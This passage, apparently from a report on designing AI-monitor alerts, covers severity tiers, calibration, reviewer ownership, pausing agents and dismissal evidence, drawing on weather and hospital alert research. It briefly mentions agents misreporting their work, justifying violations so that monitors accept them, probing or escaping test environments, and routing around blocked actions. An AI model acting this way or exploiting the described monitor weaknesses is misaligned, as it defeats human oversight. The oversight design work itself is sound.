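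Another problem is that the monitor may believe the agent, as Anthropic's offline monitor did in the PyPI incident. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that small monitors sometimes recognised a violation from a model's final answer alone, but judged the same answer acceptable after reading the model's reasoning. This became more common as training led the model to justify its violations more often. If such a monitor does send an alert, it could repeat the agent's reasoning as the innocent explanation, and the reviewer would take it for the monitor's own conclusion.

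People make the same mistake when they read an agent's account of its own work. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant believed an agent's report that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The interface in their last study relied on the agent's account by design, so it displayed a check mark even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement.

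Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their statements from a separate record of the commands the agent issued and their effects. Their system never reads the agent's description of what it did. A monitor could write the action and evidence fields of an alert the same way. The agent's reasoning is still worth showing, since it may contain the only sign of what the agent intended, but it belongs in its own field with a label such as "The agent's explanation". The monitor can write the other fields before it reads the reasoning, so that the reasoning doesn't influence them.

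## Showing severity and confidence

The rewritten alert about the outage report left out the monitor's score of 0.87, but the reviewer still needs to know how likely the behaviour is to be real and how bad it would be if so. A single suspicion score often mixes the two, so 0.87 could mean near certainty about a small problem or weak suspicion of a serious one.

Suppose one alert has a 90% chance of being true and, if true, the damage would take an hour to repair. Another has a 1% chance of being true, but the repair would take 90 hours. The expected loss is 0.9 hours in both cases, so a score that multiplies probability by loss would rank them equally. That is reasonable for ordering a queue, but reviewers should respond to the two alerts differently. The first is almost certainly true, so someone should simply repair the damage. The reviewer of the second needs to investigate whether any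 damage has happened, since it probably hasn't.

| | Probably real | Probably not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious if real** | Stop the agent and limit the damage | Pause the agent if that is cheap, and check |
| **Minor if real** | Let software repair it, and tell the user | Record it without alerting anyone |

Serious but unlikely cases are the hardest to handle, because most checks will find nothing, so reviewers will learn that they can usually dismiss these alerts safely. Minor but likely cases are easy to miss, and Anthropic's filter may have missed the two accidental job deletions this way.

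The colour of a UK national weather warning comes from a matrix of likelihood and impact. Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps* reports new labels for both scales, intended to make them clearer. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely, and someone who sees only the colour can't tell which. A monitor's alert should likewise show both severity and confidence, even if the company combines them to decide where the alert goes.

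### Damage tags on tornado warnings

In 2014, after a regional pilot, the US National Weather Service began large-scale use of impact-based warnings, which list the hazard, the source of the information and the expected impacts separately. Some warnings end with tags for quick reading, and a tornado warning can carry a damage tag of "considerable" or "catastrophic". Tags for especially serious impacts also trigger alerts on mobile phones. The source gives some idea of confidence, because a tornado that a storm spotter has seen is more certain than one that forecasters infer from radar.

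*Communicating Increased Risk* (2016), by Mark Casteel of Penn State, tested these warnings in three experiments. Participants played a plant manager who decided at three points whether to shut the plant and have employees take shelter. They said they were more likely to do both when they read impact-based warnings, but only after they reached the added text about the hazard, source and impact. This suggests that a severity label needs a reason beside it. The added text also made the warnings longer, so length may explain part of the effect. Casteel's follow-up, *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* (2017), added equally long warnings without the frightening language.

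Stronger wording eventually stops helping. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) ran two surveys in tornado-prone regions for *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings*, randomly assigning respondents warnings with different levels of projected damage. More people chose to protect themselves as the projected damage rose, until worse projections no longer made a difference.

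The total stopped rising because people changed their plans. At lower levels of projected damage, a worse forecast made people more likely both to shelter at home and to leave. At higher levels, it made them less likely to shelter and still more likely to leave for somewhere they thought safer, which can be more dangerous than staying. A reviewer who reads that an incident is catastrophic might also improvise, for example by wiping the machine and destroying the logs, so the most severe alerts need the most specific instructions.

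Other studies found less benefit. In *Does Scary Matter?* (2014), the new tornado messages did not change what people intended to do, and people found the ordinary messages more credible. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports that, in a field experiment during actual and potentially threatening weather, impact-based warnings changed behaviour no more than standard ones. People responded more when less time remained before the event. The favourable results are all about what people said they would do, so I expect a severity label to help reviewers choose which alert to open first, but I would not count on it to make them act.

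### Watches, warnings and advisories

The National Weather Service has three main headline terms. A watch means that a dangerous event is possible, a warning means that one is happening or about to happen, and an advisory means that a less serious event is happening or about to happen. A watch therefore differs from a warning in likelihood, while an advisory differs from a warning in severity, but people can't work this out from the words alone.

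According to the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Proposal*, "advisory" is the least understood term. People often confuse it with "watch", understandably, since both words suggest something less than a warning. Labelling AI monitor alerts "notice", "caution" and "elevated" would probably cause the same confusion.

The Service decided to keep "watch" and "warning" and to replace most advisories with plain-language headlines. Its *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* gives the example "FLOOD: Ponding of water in low-lying and poor drainage areas". The Service first announced the change for no earlier than 2024, then 2025, then 2026. In September 2026, it was still asking for comments on a new format for "watch, warning, and advisory" messages in *Public Information Statement 26-62*, so the old term was evidently still in use.

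Agencies and apps have built systems around these terms, and the Service gave them years to adjust. An AI company can choose clear names from the start, and the simplest ones describe what the reviewer should do.

### Severity tiers in hospital prescribing

Hospital software warns clinicians when two drugs may interact dangerously. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared hospitals that sorted these alerts by severity with hospitals that didn't. According to a later review, *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software sorted them and 34% where it didn't.

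This is the most striking result in favour of tiers, but it compares only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways. A rate of exactly 100% also suggests that the software made the most severe alerts hard or impossible to override. If so, the figure shows that a block works but isn't evidence about labels.

Elsewhere, severity made much less difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 "very severe" alerts its software produced between 2019 and 2021.

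Most of those overrides were probably reasonable, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts, and the software did not account for relevant facts about the patient. At about 35 a day, the hospital's top-tier alerts were too frequent to seem exceptional.

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus in the literature on how many tiers to use. The US Veterans Administration used two, and another proposal had five.

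### Stating a probability

Words are a poor way to express confidence. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research in which people took "probable" to mean anything from about 50% to 95%, and "possible" to mean almost any likelihood. Numbers avoid this problem if people can use them.

LeClerc's dissertation reports three experiments on that question, which Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012. They used an earlier version of the road-salting game from their false alarm study, with 120 nights and a penalty of $6,000 instead of $5,000, so salting was the better choice whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. All participants saw a temperature forecast, and some also saw advice or the chance of freezing.

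| Added to the temperature forecast | Average nightly loss compared with the best decisions | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.21 |
| "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.58 |
| "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.82 |

The advice was correct by the 17% rule, yet it did not significantly improve decisions. In the second experiment, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to some participants and its long-run benefit to others. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust. People apparently wanted information they could weigh for themselves.

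The table covers only participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The format made no significant difference for those who started with forecasts whose errors were twice as large. If a company launches a monitor before its scores are reliable, reviewers may get little from those scores later.

Stated probabilities also had a drawback that matters for serious but unlikely incidents. On nights with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, when participants should have salted, those who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't. A 20% chance seems small to someone who isn't thinking about the size of the penalty. In the third experiment, participants who saw both the probability and the advice made better decisions overall than those who saw only the temperature, but they still withheld salt on 51% to 60% of the low-probability nights that called for it.

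The reviewer of the outage report should therefore see the probability next to the stakes and the first action to take. If the alert showed only "10% chance of a leak", many reviewers would probably ignore it, even when a ten-minute check is clearly worthwhile.

### Alarms with more than one level

A monitor can also show confidence by sending different kinds of alert for different levels of confidence. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed this in 1988, calling it a "likelihood alarm", and found that it could help people divide their attention between tasks. Their experiment had only four participants, and most of the useful evidence is more recent.

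In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested 60 people on the simulated chemical plant that Manzey's group used in its other alarm experiments. Half had only one kind of alert, a red alarm. The other half had a system that raised the same number of alerts but divided them into red alarms, 88% of which were true, and amber warnings, most of which were false.

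| | Single alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No way to check:** acted on the alert | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| **Able to check:** acted without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| **Able to check:** checked first | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When participants couldn't check the alarms, they made fewer wrong decisions with the graded system. When they could, both groups were about equally accurate, but people with the graded system got more of their other work done, partly because they skipped many checks on red alarms. Reviewers of AI behaviour can usually check, so a graded system would probably save them time rather than improve their judgments.

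The saving depends on red alarms usually being true. If only 20% of them had been true, acting on 63% of them without checking would have been a serious mistake. The experiment's checks were also quick and conclusive, unlike reading a long transcript.

It isn't clear that more levels are better. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made fewer wrong decisions with four levels, including "all clear", than with three. But in a similar experiment by the same laboratory, 10 of 14 people with four levels ignored most of the lowest warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones, as they did to full alarms. They had in effect turned the system back into a single alarm with a higher threshold. An actual single alarm with that threshold did better than the four-level system, even though it missed more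 faults by design. People may sort alerts into "act" and "ignore" however many levels there are.

### Checking whether 30% means 30%

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the alerts marked 30% prove true. Checking this takes a group of alerts with similar probabilities, because a single 30% alert that turns out false doesn't show that the probability was wrong. LeClerc grouped the game's forecasts this way and found that it froze on about 11% of the nights with a stated 10% to 16% chance of freezing.

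A company can do the same with the alerts its reviewers have closed. In the earlier example, reviewers read the top 50 alerts on a ranked list each week and found about seven true cases, which over eight weeks comes to about 58 true cases in 400 alerts. Suppose the monitor had also attached a probability to each alert.

| Monitor's probability | Alerts read | Proved true | Actual share | 95% interval |
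|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 18 | 23% | 15–33% |
| 60% | 120 | 20 | 17% | 11–24% |
| 30% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 7–15% |

If the monitor's probabilities were right, 204 of the 400 alerts would have been real. The probabilities are far too high, but they still put the alerts in the right order, so the company can keep the ranking and change only what it shows. It can replace "60%" with "about 1 in 6 alerts like this one have been real". That figure comes straight from the company's records, and the wording resembles the "days like this" wording in LeClerc's experiment, which did at least as well as a percentage.

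Scores from language models need this check because many of them aren't probabilities. When a model rates suspicion from 1 to 10, a 9 has no fixed meaning. One monitor gave its top score to a quarter of harmless transcripts, so even the highest rating can be a poor guide to how likely harm is.

The other reason is the base rate. Only 0.18% of the example monitor's flags on live traffic were correct, but about 99% would be correct on a test set in which half the transcripts are harmful. A company that calibrated the monitor on that test set would tell reviewers to be almost certain about flags that are nearly always false. The company has to calibrate on live cases, and do it again when it changes the monitor, the filter or the model being monitored.

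Reviewed cases can mislead too. The table covers only the top of the list, so the company also needs to read a random sample of the rest. If reviewers wrongly dismiss true alerts, as some of Anthropic's did with flawed training environments, the recorded share of true alerts will be too low and the company will tell future reviewers to worry less. A second person could judge some of the dismissed alerts, without seeing the original decision, to show how often this happens.

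A monitor can be well calibrated without being useful. If it gave each of the 400 alerts a probability of 14.5%, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but reviewers couldn't tell which to review first. Checking the severity estimates requires a separate record of how much harm each true case did or could have done.

### A three-tier scheme

The scheme below is for the same team, which gets 514 alerts a week, 14 of them true, and has time to read 50. The number of "Pause" alerts is invented, and the other figures follow roughly from the ranked list.

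| Tier | Definition | Alerts a week | True cases a week | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Serious harm that nobody could undo, still preventable, with at least a 2% chance of being real | 3 | 0.2 | Software pauses the agent and calls a reviewer, who decides whether it may resume |
| **Review** | Other serious harm, with at least about a 9% chance of being real | 42 | 6.6 | A reviewer reads the evidence and records a decision |
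| **Log** | Everything else | 469 | 7.2 | Software repairs what it safely can. A reviewer reads five at random |

The more severe the possible harm, the lower the probability at which a check is justified. An alert with a 3% chance that an agent is sending out customer passwords goes to "Pause", while one with a 3% chance that it has deleted a file with a backup goes to "Log". This follows from the cost rule, because checking the first alert could prevent a larger loss.

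Only about 1 in 14 "Pause" alerts would be true, so reviewers could easily come to distrust the tier. The harm is limited because the pause doesn't depend on anyone believing the alert, and three interruptions a week are a small burden. The alert should also state the 1-in-14 figure so that reviewers expect false alarms.

The held upload of the outage report would go in the "Pause" tier, because nobody could recall copies of a public page. Its alert would gain the lines "If real: serious, and nobody could undo it" and "About 1 in 14 alerts in this tier have been real". The next stage of the design sets who must answer alerts in each tier and how quickly.

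### How tiers fail

Severity ratings tend to rise over time. Someone who adds a new rule to the monitor wants people to read its alerts, and will get more blame for grading a real incident too low than for grading a false one too high. Weather agencies face similar pressure. The National Weather Service plans to turn the Small Craft Advisory into a warning when it removes most advisories. X107.1's *National Weather Service to include PDS warning on some winter storms* reports that the Service is extending the label "particularly dangerous situation" to some winter storms. Both changes may be sensible, but each applies a strong term to more events.

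If "Pause" grew from 3 alerts a week to 30 without catching any more true cases, only about 1 in 140 of its alerts would be real. The team would also have time for just 15 "Review" alerts instead of 42, and would find about 3 true cases there instead of 6.6. The expected weekly counts help the team notice this growth. When a tier stays well above its expected count for several weeks, the owner of the scheme should have to move some alert types down or pay for more reviewers. Adding an even more alarming tier is unlikely to work for long, because stronger wording stopped producing more protective action in Ripberger and colleagues' surveys.

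People will ignore the lowest tier, "Log", as most participants ignored the lowest warnings in the four-stage experiment. Yet in this scheme, that tier holds about half of the true cases. Sending its 469 alerts to reviewers would only teach them to skim. It is more honest to keep the tier out of their queue and admit that nobody will read most of it.

The five random readings measure what the company is missing. They would turn up only about four true cases a year, while reading the next five alerts on the ranked list instead would find about one more true case every three weeks. But if the company dropped the random sample, a change in the monitor could push a whole category of serious incidents into "Log" without anyone knowing. Software can also move an alert up when a pattern appears, such as the same agent triggering twenty minor alerts in an hour.

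Top-tier alerts can also be so rare that nobody knows how to respond to them. None of the alerts that OpenAI reported from five months of internal monitoring reached the highest severity level. That is good news about the models if the monitor works, but it also means that staff never practiced that response on a real alert. Even the "Pause" tier would produce a true case only about once every five weeks, so each reviewer in a team of five who took turns would see about two a year.

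If the top severity tier covers ordinary irreversible accidents as well as scheming, reviewers get some real experience of pausing an agent and preserving its logs. They still need to rehearse what they don't practice in real incidents, particularly steps they can't work out under pressure, such as cutting off an agent's access without deleting the record of what it did.

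## Deciding who must act, by when, and who may dismiss an alert

Under the three-tier scheme, software pauses an agent after a "Pause" alert and calls a reviewer. The company should decide in advance who that reviewer is, how soon they must answer, what happens if they don't, what they may do, and what they must show before they dismiss the alert. Staff who have to work this out during an incident lose time.

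### One named owner

When an alert goes to a whole team, each member can assume somebody else is dealing with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every escalated flag identify one person who owns the decision, the verdicts that person can give, what the system has paused, and what will restart it. Without this information, the flag can sit unread or be passed between teams. This is design advice from the monograph's author, Stephanie Jarmak, and no experiment has tested it.

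Whoever is on call when a "Pause" alert fires should own it. The user should supply facts but leave the decision to the reviewer, because the user wants the task finished. Users can reasonably own minor alerts about their own files.

Responsibility for an alert is easiest to lose when shifts change. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming missile during a drill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the printed record of an April 2018 hearing, includes testimony from the Federal Communications Commission that the day-shift supervisor thought the midnight shift would run the drill, so the day shift ran it without supervision. A review team can guard against this kind of confusion by having the outgoing reviewer keep every open alert until the incoming one accepts it by name.

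### Blocking first and alerting afterwards

After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic built a classifier that monitors its evaluations as they run. It checks whether a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task, and then alerts a person. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a similar monitor, which is given the scope of the exercise and ends the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

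The company can instead send the alert and let the model continue, but then it bears any harm the model does before someone answers. In the PyPI incident, 15 systems ran the malicious package in about an hour. If the runs were evenly spaced, a reviewer who took 20 minutes to answer would have been too late for five of them.

Blocking has a cost too, mainly the work it interrupts when the alert is false. Let p be the chance that the alert is true, D the harm a misbehaving agent would do before a reviewer answered, and W the work lost by stopping a harmless one. Stopping first is better when

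p × D > (1 − p) × W

About 1 in 14 "Pause" alerts is true, so interrupting the agent on every such alert is worthwhile only if the damage prevented by a true alert is more than 13 times the work lost to a false one. If ending the task throws away 20 hours of work, the damage must take more than 260 hours to repair. If software only pauses the agent and a reviewer answers in 20 minutes, the damage must take more than about four hours and 20 minutes to repair.

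Pausing is therefore the better default for agents doing real work. Ending the task makes more sense in an evaluation, because the company can rerun it and a run in which the model left the test environment is probably useless as a measurement.

Blocking only that action would disrupt even less work, but the agent could try another way to do the same thing, as the agent with the outage report did. The pause must also cover everything the agent has started, including other agents.

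Automatic blocking creates another problem during training, because the model may learn to avoid whatever triggers the monitor. Anthropic modified the version of the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### How long the owner has

No one seems to have published measurements of how quickly people answer alerts about AI agents. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that use TREWS, software that reads patient records and warns clinicians of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician who gets the alert opens a page and records whether they think the patient has sepsis.

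Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the TREWS software at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes their analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had identified before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others, a relative reduction of about 19%.

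Something other than the quick confirmation may explain the difference. Clinicians probably confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could help the patient regardless of the alert. The comparison could also understate the benefit of quick confirmation, because staff may hurry to the patients who look sickest, who are more likely to die. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but a patient's record is unlikely to show how busy the ward was.

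The study also can't show that three hours is the right deadline. The researchers used three hours to divide the patients into groups, and did not test a three-hour limit for clinicians against a longer one.

Two randomised trials remove most of the confounding, but they compared having an alert with not having one, so they support sending alerts but do not measure the benefit of answering them sooner. In the first, described in the same review, a sepsis warning together with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 among 598 emergency patients. In the second, at a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies and estimated that alerts reduce deaths from sepsis by 29%, but only six of the studies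 were randomised, and the calculation started from the results of the other 30.

TREWS is more useful for estimating how often people miss a deadline. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of 31,591 alerts within an hour and for 73% within three hours. About 3,500 alerts never got one. Some clinicians may have treated the patient without entering an evaluation, so these figures probably understate how many responded. But a company should expect a single reviewer to miss many alerts. If each unanswered alert had passed to a second clinician after an hour, and that clinician had answered at the same rate, 78% of alerts would have had an answer within two hours. That estimate is optimistic, because whatever keeps the first clinician busy may also affect the second.

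Since no study gives a deadline, the company should set one based on how fast the harm grows. An alert about a held upload can wait a few minutes for its owner, but one about a report that is already public should go to the backup almost immediately.

Acknowledging an alert and deciding what to do about it need separate deadlines. A reviewer can acknowledge it within five minutes and then take half an hour to read the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, which found that time pressure made people's mistakes from over-trusting a machine more severe but not more frequent. A tight deadline for the decision could have the same effect on reviewers.

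### The power to stop the agent

Naming someone to handle an alert does little good if that person lacks the means to act. Jarmak's monograph describes four conditions for effective oversight, proposed by Sterz and colleagues (2024). The person must be able to stop or change the action, see the relevant evidence, exercise real judgment, and intend to do the job. Nobody has validated this framework empirically, but it is easy to check a proposed procedure against the conditions. The monograph also cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require.

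The owner of a "Pause" alert should not need a manager's approval to refuse the action, keep the agent paused, end its task, withdraw its access, or take down anything it has published. Owners also need to know that they have these powers. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, federal inspectors found that Hawaii's officials were unsure how to announce that the missile warning was false. The officials contacted the Federal Emergency Management Agency twice for help, although they already had the authority to send the notice themselves.

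European law will require similar powers for some systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article sets no deadline for answering an alert.

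The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent that writes a company's internal software usually falls outside the high-risk categories, so even after those dates Article 14 would not apply to most of the monitors that AI companies run on their own agents.

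### When nobody answers

Silence should never count as approval. If the on-call reviewer doesn't acknowledge a "Pause" alert, the system should call a backup and then a manager, while the agent stays paused. After a longer period without a response, software can end the task and save the agent's work and logs. An unread "Review" alert should stay on record as unread, because closing it as harmless would make the monitor look less accurate than it is and hide a shortage of reviewers.

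The block also has to stay in place when part of the system fails. Jarmak built an approval queue for actions that an agent could not take on its own authority, but an audit later found that some scripts continued without approval when a required component was missing. A monitor that can't reach its paging service should keep the action on hold.

By the time a reviewer answers an alert, the file may have changed. Suppose the agent adds a customer list to the outage report after the reviewer reads it but before they approve the upload. The approval should apply only to the version the reviewer saw, and the system should require a new approval if the file has changed.

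A pause should cover no more than the risk requires, because one unclear alert that stops every agent in the company will create pressure to remove the control. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example when the paused agent was restoring a failed service, so the procedure needs an emergency bypass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording who used the bypass, why, how far the exception extends, what evidence was available, and what must happen afterwards.

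### What a dismissal requires

If a reviewer dismisses a true alert, probably nobody will look at it again, whereas the next person can correct the mistake of escalating a false one. Closing an alert should therefore take more evidence than escalating it, but people and software often require less. For instance, some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on flawed training environments.

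Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied how language-model agents dismiss security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded computer activity, including a staged attack, and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before escalating or dismissing each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and even the best missed 40% of the attack alerts.

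Agents often treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across all five methods, agents that had found no records dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts, so 82% of these dismissals were correct. Dismissing alerts at random would have been correct just as often, because 82% of all the alerts were harmless.

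A search that finds nothing is evidence against an alert only if it would have found something had the alert been correct. A reviewer who searches the wrong hour or account will find nothing in either case. One quick test is to search the same log for an event that certainly happened. If that search also finds nothing, the reviewer can't use the log to clear the agent.

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system with different standards for escalating and dismissing alerts. It escalates an alert only if it finds concrete evidence of malicious activity, and dismisses one only if it finds positive evidence of a harmless cause or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. It made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, or 18.4% of the total, compared with 8.5% to 14.0%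 for the other methods, but only about 12 of the 230 were false.

The improvement is large, but the study didn't test the dismissal standard separately from the rest of the design. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may handle empty searches better. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, and no human analysts took part. The study is a good reason to require evidence for dismissals, but it doesn't measure how much the rule would help a team of people.

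A reviewer who dismisses an alert from an AI monitor should have to write down the innocent explanation, the record that supports it, and any search that found nothing. For example, the reviewer could write "The report has a 'Public' label, added by its owner on Monday" rather than just "Looks fine." If the reviewer can't find a supporting record, the alert should stay unresolved or go to someone with more access.

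Suppose the rule raises the average review time from 10 minutes to 12, so that the team in the earlier example reads 42 alerts a week instead of 50. On the ranked list, the team would see 6.6 true cases instead of 7.3. To make as many correct responses as before, it would have to respond correctly to 91% of the true cases instead of 82.5%. That seems achievable for serious alerts, where careful review helps most, but a minor alert needs only a short reason.

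### A second reader

Of the roughly 44 alerts the same team dismisses each week, about 1.3 are true. A second person would need more than seven hours to reread all 44 and would catch about one true alert. In the same time, that person could review the next 44 alerts on the ranked list, where they would find about 2.5 more true alerts and respond correctly to two of them. Rereading every dismissal is therefore a poor use of a reviewer's time while so many alerts go unread.

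A second reading is a much better use of time in the "Pause" tier, where mistakes do the most harm and rereading the week's three or so alerts would take only half an hour. Article 14 has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

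The FCC also recommended a second sign-off before an agency sends a high-impact public alert. In Hawaii, the employee who sent the warning was the only person who thought the threat was real, so a second officer would have stopped the warning. A monitor shouldn't wait for a second person before it pauses an agent, because a reviewer can easily reverse a pause. Steps that nobody can reverse, such as releasing a held upload or wiping a machine, should require a second sign-off.

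A language model could do the second reading more cheaply, but how useful it is depends on how the review is designed. In two of the methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its own decision. One review stage corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Their own system divides the roles among three agents. One investigates and commits to a conclusion, another challenges it after seeing the evidence but not the reasoning, and a third decides. The final decision differed from the first agent's conclusion on 31 alerts. In all 31 cases, it correctly cleared a harmless alert that the first agent had wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the first agent had dismissed.

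A smaller test with 300 alerts gave a similar result. The investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system. The full system's extra readers saved analysts' time by reducing false escalations from about five to about one, but the system used more than five times as much text. It cost about 11 cents an alert, so 514 alerts a week of similar length would cost about $56, though agents' transcripts may be much longer.

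A human second reader should likewise see the evidence before the first reader's verdict. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides some support for this order. In its experiment, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that these measures reduced over-reliance on the AI, while explanations did not. The measures didn't eliminate over-reliance, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. People also gave the most effective versions the worst ratings.

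An alert can hide the monitor's probability and its innocent explanation until the reviewer has read the evidence and written one line of judgment, although the reviewer will still know that the monitor found something suspicious. Reviewers would find this tiresome on 50 alerts a week and might start typing anything to get past it, but it is a small nuisance on three "Pause" alerts a week. A company should judge the measure by the mistakes it prevents, not by a satisfaction survey, because reviewers would probably favour removing it.

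### Retracting a false alert

Hawaii's false warning went out at 8:07 a.m. By 8:10 the head of the state's defence department had contacted the US Pacific Command to confirm that there was no missile. At 8:13 the state cancelled the alert, which stopped further broadcasts but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on Twitter at 8:20, but did not send one to phones, radio and television, where the warning had appeared, until 8:45.

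Most of the 38 minutes before the correction passed after officials had confirmed that the threat was false. The FCC told the Senate Commerce Committee that the drill's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert, and recommended sending corrections through the same system as the original alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

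Los Angeles County responded faster to a mistaken alert in January 2025. An evacuation warning meant for the area around the Kenneth Fire went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025), a summary from the congressman's office, traces the error to software that failed to upload the map of the intended area and did not warn the sender. The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later.

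Even so, some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. Los Angeles County (2025) attributed these "echoes" to phone equipment that came back online after losing power. The congressman's report cited overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. Either way, people couldn't easily tell an old warning from a new one. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates, and the software now warns a sender who is about to alert the whole county.

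Neither review measured whether a faster correction preserves trust, but the practical lessons apply to AI monitors. If a monitor pages five people and pauses an agent by mistake, all five should get a correction through the same channel, with the alert's number and time. If the alert is only deleted from the queue, someone may keep investigating or leave the agent paused.

The correction should also explain the error, for example "The monitor mistook test passwords for real ones, and we have fixed the rule." This gives reviewers a reason to trust the next alert, which "false alarm" alone does not. If the facts are still unclear, the owner can first send "We are checking whether this alert is correct. The agent is still paused." The final retraction should meet the same standard of evidence as a dismissal, because retracting a true alert would be worse than retracting a false one slowly.

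### One alert from minute zero to closure

The procedure below handles the held upload of the outage report. The people and times are invented.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Software holds the upload, pauses the agent and everything it has started, saves the logs, and pages Tom Reyes, the reviewer on call. |
| 5 | Reyes hasn't answered, so the system pages the backup, Ana Lindqvist. |
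| 7 | Lindqvist acknowledges the alert and becomes its owner. Reyes sees that she has it. |
| 9 | She reads the user's request and the agent's commands, with the monitor's explanation still hidden, and writes: "Probably a real leak. The user asked for the team drive." |
| 12 | She reads the explanation and opens the report. It has no "Public" label, and it names two customers. |
| 13 | She refuses the upload and withdraws the agent's permission to create public pages. |
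| 18 | She searches the website's log for other pages from this session and finds none. A search for a page she knows exists does find it, so the log is working. |
| 25 | The user, Priya Nair, confirms that she wanted the report on the team drive and restores the agent's access to it. Lindqvist lets the agent resume. |
| 30 | Lindqvist records the alert as true, with her evidence. She tells Nair and Reyes that no data left the company and that the agent is running again. |
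| Next day | The team finds out why Reyes didn't answer and checks whether other agents can create public pages. |

If the report had carried a "Public" label, Lindqvist could have cited it as evidence for dismissing the alert. A second reader would then have checked the label before she released the upload. If neither Lindqvist nor Reyes had answered, the system would have paged a manager at minute 10. At minute 60 it would have ended the task, saved the draft report and left the upload unsent.

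## Testing whether alerts lead to action

The outage-report alert was closed half an hour after the first page, and every step worked. To find out whether that is typical, a company has to follow known harmful cases from the agent's action to the reviewer's response.

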